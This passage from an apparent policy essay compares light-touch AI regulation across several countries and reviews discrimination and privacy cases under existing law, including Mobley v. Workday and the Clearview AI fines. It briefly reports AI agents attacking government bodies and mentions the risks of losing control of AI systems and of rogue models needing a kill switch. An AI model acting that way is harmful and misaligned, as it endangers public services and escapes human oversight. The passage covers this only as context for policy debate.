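This is a bold version of the claim that existing law already covers AI, and it is unconvincing. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but this is not a prohibition, and a developer with enough money could buy licences. Copyright law is also limited by territory. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted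 that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. So copyright might discourage a company from training a dangerous model in Britain, but it doesn't stop a foreign company from training one abroad and selling access to British customers.

Within two weeks the government was considering new powers. Narayan said in a statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that "We cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. He said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies, to cover the risk of losing control of an AI system. One idea was to identify and report near misses, as aviation does. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

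Much of that day's package involved no regulation. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments, and ministers extended the programme. A government that regulates lightly can reduce some risks by strengthening its own defences, and this probably helps whatever it decides about regulating developers.

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes far broader powers. On Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models, and punish those that refuse,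 and the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. Smith also complains that the amendment arrived so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it.

Both descriptions could prove right, because a broad power can support narrow rules. The later regulations will determine what companies must do. But if Smith is right about the scope, the UK has added AI powers to a law about something else, and those powers would cover many of the same companies as the frontier bill it never introduced.

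### Why ministers still reject an AI law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a frontier AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He mainly worried that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Corbett (2026) quotes him in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

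Reynolds's argument is about bargaining power, not whether existing law covers the danger. The leading developers are American, and a company that dislikes British rules can delay a product in Britain without losing much. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about Parliament's legal powers, but Reynolds is asking whether companies would accept those terms. The EU has over six times as many people as Britain, so it has a better chance of making companies accept its terms.

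According to Constantin, officials also fear that a new regulator could cost the AI Security Institute its early access to American models. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists but depends on companies for access. Its EU counterpart has fewer staff but can demand documents and impose fines. The British arrangement works as long as developers want to cooperate, and it is least dependable when a developer has found something it would rather not share.

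In the October speech, Narayan drew a comparison with early factory regulation. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, but they achieved little because nobody enforced them. That year it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used the example to explain why expert institutions matter as well as laws. It also supports the argument that institutions need legal powers, since the inspectors would have been of little use if mill owners could have turned them away.

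Britain's approach therefore remains light-touch in name, since it has no AI act and ministers still oppose one. In practice, it has made some uses of AI a crime, plans a facial recognition law with an accompanying regulator, and has a contested new power over AI in essential services.

### Washington against the states

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days after revoking it, Trump ordered officials to remove policies that held back American AI.

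Scrapping federal rules was easier than blocking state laws, which make up most of the AI laws in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of those state laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again.

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of these laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He singled out Colorado's act. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the order's effects have been uneven. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, and the state replaced its act within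 weeks. But New York's governor signed a frontier AI law eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in 2026 with the strictest such law yet.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a proposal for a national framework that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". The framework would leave AI to existing federal regulators and create no new rule-making agency. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

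Part of this is the standard case for relying on existing law, but the White House also wanted to go beyond existing law by stopping states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Ordinary injury law sometimes holds a company responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, so the proposal would give AI developers a protection that many other manufacturers don't have. Zephyr Teachout objects to this kind of special treatment.

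The federal government hasn't been consistently hands-off either. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. A year later the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a government review of new models before release, which would have gone further than the Biden order Trump had scrapped. In the October statement, Narayan credited talks with the developers and the American government for preserving British access to unreleased models. That suggests Washington has some influence over who sees a model early, which is hard to reconcile with leaving everything to the market.

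Two congressmen also had doubts, and in July 2026 they introduced a bill to let the government shut down rogue models in an emergency, according to *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026).

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) thinks many of the new members want heavy regulation but will have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch, and hopes for a modest compromise. A bargain is conceivable because Democrats need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to enact strict federal rules, and the administration needs Democratic votes to preempt state laws. Without a bargain, the state laws stay, and the federal light-touch policy would survive without giving companies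 the single national standard that was supposed to be its main benefit.

### Japan, Singapore, India and Australia

Japan has an AI law that imposes almost nothing. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the act has been fully in force since that September. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to write a national AI plan, which the cabinet approved in December. Companies have to cooperate with government policy, but the act sets no fines for refusing. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can investigate, give advice and publish information. General law covers the rest, so the rejected bookkeeper would get nothing from the act itself. Japan therefore belongs with the light-touch countries even though it has an AI statute.

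Singapore began with voluntary frameworks. The government published a model framework for companies in 2019, added one for generative AI in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. It also offers free software for testing AI systems. Lawmakers passed binding rules where they saw a particular danger. In October 2024, ahead of the May 2025 vote, they banned realistic fake videos and recordings of candidates during elections. A social media company that ignores an order to remove one faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

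Singapore also shows that a government can rely on existing law only where a relevant law exists. Until recently it had only guidelines against discrimination in hiring, so an AI guideline had no general statute to build on. Parliament passed a Workplace Fairness Act in January 2025 and planned to bring it into force in 2027. The Act covers age but exempts firms with fewer than 25 employees. This general law will probably do more for older applicants than any of the AI frameworks.

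In March 2024 India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get permission before they released untested AI models to the public. Startups objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement after two weeks. In guidelines published in November 2025, the ministry concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law for the time being, since existing laws could deal with many of the risks. Three months later the government amended its internet rules. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36. India avoided an AI statute, but platforms might still find the three-hour deadline burdensome.

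Australia moved from AI-specific regulation towards existing law. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out and relied on general law, existing regulators and a new AI safety institute. The summer's incidents soon tested this approach. Breese lists Australia among the countries where AI agents attacked government bodies.

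One binding requirement remains in Australia's privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies whether they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The retail chain would have to disclose its CV tool, but it could do so in a policy that hardly any applicant reads, which is a weaker remedy than telling the bookkeeper directly.

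Most of these binding rules cover visible harms, such as a fake sexual image, a false video of a candidate or a hacked hospital. Victims complain, newspapers report the harm, and legislators learn that existing law doesn't quite cover it, which is how waiting is meant to work. Governments have been much slower to act on harms that people can't see, such as biased scoring, and Australia's disclosure duty is one of the few exceptions. This may be because biased scoring is less serious than deepfakes, but the same pattern would appear if biased scoring were common and nobody noticed.

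### Do light-touch countries do better?

Supporters of the light-touch approach often point to the success of American AI. Stanford University's AI Index tracks private investment in AI companies, and its figures for 2024 make the American lead obvious. The last column divides them by population:

| | Private AI investment, 2024 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $109.1 billion | about $320 |
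| **United Kingdom** | $4.5 billion | about $65 |
| **Sweden** (EU) | $4.3 billion | about $410 |
| **France** (EU) | $2.6 billion | about $40 |
| **Germany** (EU) | $2.0 billion | about $25 |
| **Japan** | $0.9 billion | less than $10 |

American investment rose to about $286 billion in 2025, but the other light-touch countries haven't had the same success. Japan attracted less than any of the three EU countries in the table, though its economy is far larger than Sweden's. The UK attracted more than France and Germany, while Sweden received more per person than the United States. A few large deals can greatly change a small country's total, so Sweden's rank in a single year means little, though it does show that EU membership doesn't keep investors away.

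The American lead is also older than the AI Act. In 2020, the year before the European Commission proposed the law, the AI Index put private AI investment at $23.6 billion in the United States and $1.9 billion in the UK, a ratio of about 12 to 1. By 2024 the ratio was about 24 to 1. These ratios are rough because the index has changed some of its methods. Neither country had a broad national AI law in those years, so something other than AI legislation must have caused most of the gap.

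**Capital** is the most obvious candidate. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States 52%. An AI company that needs $10 billion can raise it much more easily in California than in Paris or Tokyo, regardless of the law.

Computing power is similarly concentrated. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the large AI clusters Epoch tracked. Developers that need such clusters tend to build near them, and the investment those developers attract pays for more clusters.

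The size of the home market matters because training a model costs about the same however many customers it has. An American company has a home market of about 340 million people who mostly share a language and a legal system. A British company's home market also speaks English but is only a fifth the size, while an EU company's is larger but has two dozen official languages. These advantages reinforce one another and have little to do with AI law. A fair comparison is impossible because no two countries differ in their AI laws and little else.

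Business adoption may be a better measure, since companies can use AI without building it. According to Eurostat, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The UK's statistics office put the British share at 23% that September. The US Census Bureau's figure that autumn was about 10%.

The surveys behind those numbers asked different questions of different sets of firms, so they don't show that the least regulated of the three economies was the slowest to adopt AI. The Census Bureau included very small firms and asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The European survey left out firms with fewer than ten employees and listed various AI technologies. American adoption has also risen quickly since then. For Japan, the best figures come from a government survey that asked people in several countries the same questions. In the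 results published in 2025, just over half of Japanese respondents' companies used generative AI, compared with about nine in ten in both the United States and Germany. Germany has the AI Act and Japan doesn't, so regulation of that kind evidently isn't what is holding Japanese companies back.

Differences within the EU are larger. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian firms, and the same AI Act applied to both. Income, digital skills and the mix of industries probably explain most of that difference, and they could easily explain a gap of three percentage points between the UK and the EU.

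The AI Act's high-risk duties haven't started, so any EU firms holding back because of them are acting in anticipation. A survey that only counts AI users can't show whether firms are holding back for that reason or because they lack money or interest.

Figures on model releases come closer to measuring the effect of regulation. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames "regulatory friction". But the UK had no AI act, so something else must have caused its 7%, perhaps privacy or online safety law, or a company's decision to launch at home first. If the same causes operate in the EU, as they presumably do, the AI Act and any other rules found only in the EU might account for the remaining 4 points.

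British founders give a similarly mixed account. The Prime Minister's Office reports that nearly a third of the leaders of UK AI startups were thinking of moving abroad "due to regulatory complexity and capital constraints", even though the UK is one of the countries best known for light-touch regulation. The figure combines two reasons, so it doesn't show how many would stay if the rules were simpler but money were still scarce.

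A country's position in AI may also affect how it regulates. Reynolds rejected an AI law because Britain depends on American models and can't risk losing them. If other governments think the same way, weakness in AI will lead countries to regulate lightly, and comparing countries would then make light regulation look worse than it is. The United States may bias the comparison the other way, because it has both the world's leading AI companies and the best-funded lobby against regulating them.

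## Court cases: discrimination by AI under existing law

Governments that rely on existing law assume that judges will apply it to AI. American discrimination law is a good test of this assumption, because Congress passed the main statutes in the 1960s and people have since sued over software that screens job applicants, tenants and borrowers. Judges have mostly accepted that these statutes can cover such software, but proving that a particular tool discriminates has been much harder.

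### Measuring unequal results

The bookkeeper would probably have to rely on disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance.

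Suppose the CV tool screens 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or over, and passes 300 of the younger group and 210 of the older group.

- The pass rates are 30% for younger applicants and 21% for older ones.
- The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one: 21 / 30 = 0.70.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The CV tool would have had to pass 240 older applicants to reach 0.8. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age, though the same calculation works for any group.

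The rule is a rough guide and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. If a tool passes three of ten younger applicants and two of ten older ones, the ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold, but passing one more older applicant would make the groups equal. If it passes 30% of 100,000 younger applicants and 25% of 100,000 older ones, the ratio is 0.83, above the threshold, but 5,000 fewer older people get through, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. A gap of nine percentage points gives a ratio of 0.70 when the pass rates are 30% and 21%, but 0.90 when they are 90% and 81%.

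Even when the gap is real, the employer can defend the practice. In race and sex cases, it must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and it can still lose if it refused an equally good alternative that discriminates less. Age cases are easier for employers, who need only prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Recent experience with accounting software might qualify as such a factor, but resemblance to past recruits would be harder to defend.

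### *Mobley v. Workday*

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned him down. He said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and had never been hired. He applied to one company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. His CV listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which suggested his age and race.

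Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that Mobley hadn't given enough facts to show that the discrimination statutes covered Workday, but she let him try again. Workday argued that the statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that it only sells software.

In July 2024, Lin issued the most important ruling so far on whether the old statutes cover AI vendors (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it didn't find workers for its customers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers let Workday's software reject some applicants and advance others. She found nothing in the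 statutes that treats an automated agent differently from a human one.

Lin imagined a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, to show what would follow from Workday's position. Employers who didn't know about the programming wouldn't have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Workday wanted to leave such problems to legislators, but Lin saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already included agents in the law.

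This is good evidence for the view that existing law can adapt, but the reasoning has limits. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, explains that Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet or email program, to which employers delegate no responsibility. An ordinary chatbot used to rank CVs falls somewhere between the two, because it does part of a recruiter's work but its maker may never have offered it for hiring.

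Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue. She thought the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data, made those claims plausible. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminated.

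An applicant can be rejected 100 times in a row without bias. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites a Workday witness who said that more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers went through the company's recruiting software in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time, which is nearly 400 people in a million. The plaintiffs therefore need data on how whole groups fared to show discrimination.

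Lin provisionally approved the group age claim in May 2025. This was only the first of two steps, and plaintiffs almost always meet its low standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Lin thought the whole group shared the question of whether the system disadvantaged older people, even though group members had applied for different jobs at different companies. Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. She replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

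### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees but not job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts had already accepted that argument. Those courts cover six states, including Illinois and Florida, and a district judge in California can't overrule them. So the bookkeeper might have a federal claim in San Francisco, but not in Miami, over the CV tool's unequal results.

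This gap exists whether or not an employer uses AI. An applicant in Miami would have the same problem if a human recruiter preferred recent graduates. Congress could close the gap by adding applicants to the age statute. An AI law that didn't change the statute would still leave older applicants without this protection when employers hire without AI.

Lin dismissed some other claims in March but let the plaintiffs correct them. On 22 June she accepted most of the corrections. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law couldn't protect people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs replied that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin found this connection sufficient (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). If higher courts agree, one state's general law could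 protect applicants across the country from a vendor based in that state.

The June ruling also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, to proceed. She argues that a tool can infer illness from medical leave or gaps in a work history and then reject people because of it. Lin rejected a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

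In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. She thought an early appeal wouldn't bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Her refusal means that higher courts may not settle the question for years.

### Finding the evidence

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data they need. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected both. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests didn't oblige the company to disclose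 them.

She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them. The plaintiffs did obtain access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools on its own applicants.

The bias-testing ruling gives companies an incentive to put their lawyers in charge of bias tests so that the results stay confidential, as Maatman and colleagues advise. But one of Beeler's reasons for protecting Workday's data was that the company hadn't submitted it to a regulator. A law that requires companies to test for bias and report the results, such as New York City's bias-audit law, could therefore produce evidence that they can't keep confidential by involving lawyers. That is a stronger argument for a narrow AI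 rule than the claim that discrimination law doesn't cover AI.

The missing data now threatens the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the papers Workday filed on 10 November. The company says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. It also says the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If the company is right, the plaintiffs still have no impact ratio for the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, or for older applicants in general.

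Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison doesn't rule out discrimination by the tools, because most applications fail with or without them. If a tool halved older applicants' chances from 8% to 4%, nearly all of them would report rejection or silence either way.

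By early December 2026, three years and nine months after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Several other questions remain open:

- Did Workday really act as its customers' agent? Lin has decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make it one.
- Can the applicants sue as a group? Lin will hear arguments on this in March 2027, on both the age claim and the proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability.
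- If the tools do disadvantage some groups, can Workday justify the way they work?
- Will higher courts accept Lin's reading of the age statute?

Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, suspects that Workday's strategy is to fight everything and delay, and expects the case to last for months or even years more. Hiring cases that don't involve AI can also be slow. Applicants sued the accounting firm PwC in 2016 over recruitment practices that they said favoured younger people, and the firm settled for nearly $12 million in 2021.

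### Three settlements

Cases with clearer evidence have ended sooner. The EEOC, the federal agency for employment discrimination, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup in May 2022 and settled 16 months later. According to HR Dive, the agency said the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. One applicant had noticed when she was rejected immediately after giving her real date of birth, then got an interview after reapplying with a later one.

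The company denied the allegations but paid $365,000 (EEOC, 2023). The software had rejected more than 200 people, so the payment came to at most about $1,800 each, probably too little for any of them to sue alone. The case was easy to prove because the alleged rule used age directly. A program from the 1980s could have applied the same rule, so the case shows little about how well the law works against a model that has learned to penalise early graduation years.

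Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a government voucher that would pay much of her rent, but a landlord turned her down after SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. She and other tenants sued SafeRent in 2022. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. SafeRent said the landlord made the decision. A judge let much of the case continue in 2023, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million in 2024 without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had checked the score for fairness.

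In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Campbell's office said Earnest hadn't properly tested its automated lending model for unfair results. The model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the office said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and report to the state. Those duties resemble the ones in AI-specific laws, but the state imposed them on one company by enforcing general consumer and lending law.

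Settlements like these can change a company's behaviour without a new statute, but they don't bind other companies. Because no court decided whether SafeRent or Earnest had broken the law, other vendors still don't know how large a disparity is acceptable or what would justify it.

### When the government stops enforcing

Existing law depends on people willing to enforce it. In his order of 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to stop using the doctrine as far as the law allows. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) explains that Trump argued in the order that the doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. An employer worried about the four-fifths rule might well be tempted to hire by quota, but quotas can be illegal discrimination, and an employer with a good reason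 for its practice has a defence.

The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, but it later deleted its guidance on assessing software for unequal results. In September 2025 it told its staff to close the remaining complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The agency can still bring a case like iTutorGroup, where a company sets an age limit on purpose, but deliberate discrimination is the easiest kind for a careful company to keep out of its software.

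Defenders of existing law can reply that a president can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the *Mobley* case has continued since the order. Lin relied on the EEOC's older interpretation of the age statute in her March ruling. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can also sue under existing law, which is an advantage over Colorado's new AI law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

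States have also continued to act against disparate impact. The Earnest settlement came less than three months after the order. Law360 reports that New York and New Jersey have adopted their own protections against disparate impact, and Mills notes that since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The Illinois rule is AI-specific, but legislators put it in the state's general human-rights statute, so existing institutions can enforce it.

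These replies show that enforcement hasn't ended, but private and state enforcement don't fully replace the EEOC. The agency can demand an employer's records before it sues and can take cases too small to interest private lawyers. Even in a large case, private enforcement depends on how well the lawyers handle it. In January 2026 Lin said evidence indicated that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. State protection also varies, so a rejected applicant's chances depend partly on where the employer or the vendor is based.

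### Discrimination that nobody detects

Few people have sued over AI hiring tools, although surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) found that more than 80% of American employers use them. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know an employer used AI and that such cases are complicated to bring. The tools may also be fairer than critics fear, and the small number of lawsuits is consistent with either explanation.

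The settled cases all began with an unusual source of information. The iTutorGroup applicant tried a different birth date, Louis received a message telling her that a screening service had rejected her, and the Massachusetts attorney general could demand Earnest's records. American law has long required lenders to explain refusals, and landlords to tell people when a screening report counted against them. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, tests whether consumer-reporting law gives job applicants similar rights over AI-generated profiles. If it does, existing law could give applicants some of the notice they now lack.

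Court records can't show how common biased scoring is until applicants get that notice. If AI features screened only a tenth of the 356 million applications that went through Workday's software in 2024, and bias removed one in every 1,000 of those, it would have caused about 35,600 rejections that year. The applicants would have received the same emails as other rejected applicants, and the court records could look the same as they do now.

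## Enforcement cases: privacy, deception and false content under existing law

Cases about deception and false content show how well general law works when victims know what happened. An airline passenger who gets wrong information from a chatbot finds out when the airline refuses a refund, and a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture often hears about it from people who have seen it. Rejected applicants, by contrast, rarely know that software scored them. Privacy cases fall between these two groups, because people seldom learn that a company has collected their data until a journalist or regulator finds out.

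### Europe's privacy law: Clearview and OpenAI

Clearview AI, the facial recognition company sued in Illinois, claims to have more than 60 billion photos from the internet, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. It sells searches that identify a person from a picture. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers this business even though it isn't a law about AI. The GDPR requires any company that uses personal data to have a legal basis, and it sets stricter conditions for biometric data such as measurements of a face.

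Privacy groups complained about Clearview AI to five European authorities in May 2021. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that all five found the company's practices illegal. The Dutch data protection authority later reached the same conclusion.

| | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | February 2022 | €20 million |
| **United Kingdom** | May 2022 | £7.6 million |
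| **Greece** | July 2022 | €20 million |
| **France** | October 2022 and May 2023 | €25.2 million |
| **Austria** | May 2023 | None |
| **Netherlands** | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The French authority first ordered Clearview to stop in December 2021, less than seven months after the complaint. But noyb says Clearview, an American company, has ignored its EU fines, which total almost €96 million. Clearview didn't object to the Dutch fine, so it can no longer appeal, according to Pinsent Masons. The authorities have found no way to collect the money. noyb has therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could put Clearview's managers at risk of prison, especially if they travel to Europe.

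Clearview did appeal in Britain, where the courts have spent years on whether the law covers a foreign company that works for foreign police forces. One tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, and a higher one mostly sided with the regulator in 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the next hearing, three days in October 2026, more than four years after the fine. Clearview denies that it monitors people's behaviour, which is one of the conditions for applying British law to a company abroad. It also says an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

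Italy's case against OpenAI also failed over jurisdiction, although a company with a large European business has more to lose. In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data in training, had failed to report a data breach to it and had no age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without examining these claims.

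Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU base in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that Italy's regulator lost its power to act then.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the subsidiary existed. If they are right, a company could launch a product from abroad, wait for investigations to begin, and then end them all by opening an office. The ruling came from a single trial judge, so a higher court may reject it.

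The fine was the only final GDPR decision on the launch of a generative AI product, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But the GDPR also affected AI companies in other ways. OpenAI added an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training on Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year, and Meta then offered users better ways to object. When the same regulator went to court in August 2024 to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, X gave in the next month. Regulators got these changes from companies that wanted to keep doing business in Europe, whereas Clearview had little reason to cooperate.

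### America without a general privacy law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so relying on existing law offers much weaker protection there. A company in the EU has to justify collecting facial data at all, while in most American states a person who objects has to find another law that applies.

Illinois is an exception because of its 2008 biometric privacy act. The act covers only one kind of data, so it is less general than the GDPR, but it long predates the current AI boom. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to sue Clearview, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop giving private companies access to its database unless it complied with the act. Clearview's customers are now government agencies and their contractors. Europe's fines haven't demonstrably changed the company as much as this state law has, probably because an American court can enforce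 its orders against an American company.

People elsewhere in the country have fared worse. A separate class action produced the settlement that Curl and Rozenshtein put at $50 million. Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment, so it promised a 23% stake in the company instead. The Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement in July 2026 in *In re Clearview AI*. People in Illinois would have received ten shares each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody who belonged only to the last group had agreed to the split. The court called the nationwide claim "speculative" because no biometric law supported it.

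Clearview's finances also fit Shavell's model of a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. The mediator thought a trial might use up all of the company's assets before any victim received anything.

Even Illinois has reduced the damages a company can owe. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a victim can now recover only once, rather than once per scan, even in cases that were already pending. At $1,000 per violation, an employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 500 working days could have recovered $1 million under the old reading but can now recover $1,000. Although $1 million was absurdly high for the use of a time clock, $1,000 per employee may be too little to worry a large company.

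The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap with its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In December 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single picture triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Staff followed or searched innocent customers, and the FTC said false alerts were more likely in areas with many Black or Asian residents.

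The FTC's order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years and made it delete the photos and any software developed from them. Without the software requirement, a company could keep what it had learned from data it should never have used. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, and it included no fine. The FTC generally can't impose one for a first unfair practice, and Rite Aid was bankrupt. The chain closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban expired. Other retailers can see from the order what the FTC objects to, but they aren't bound by it.

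### Chatbots and false promises

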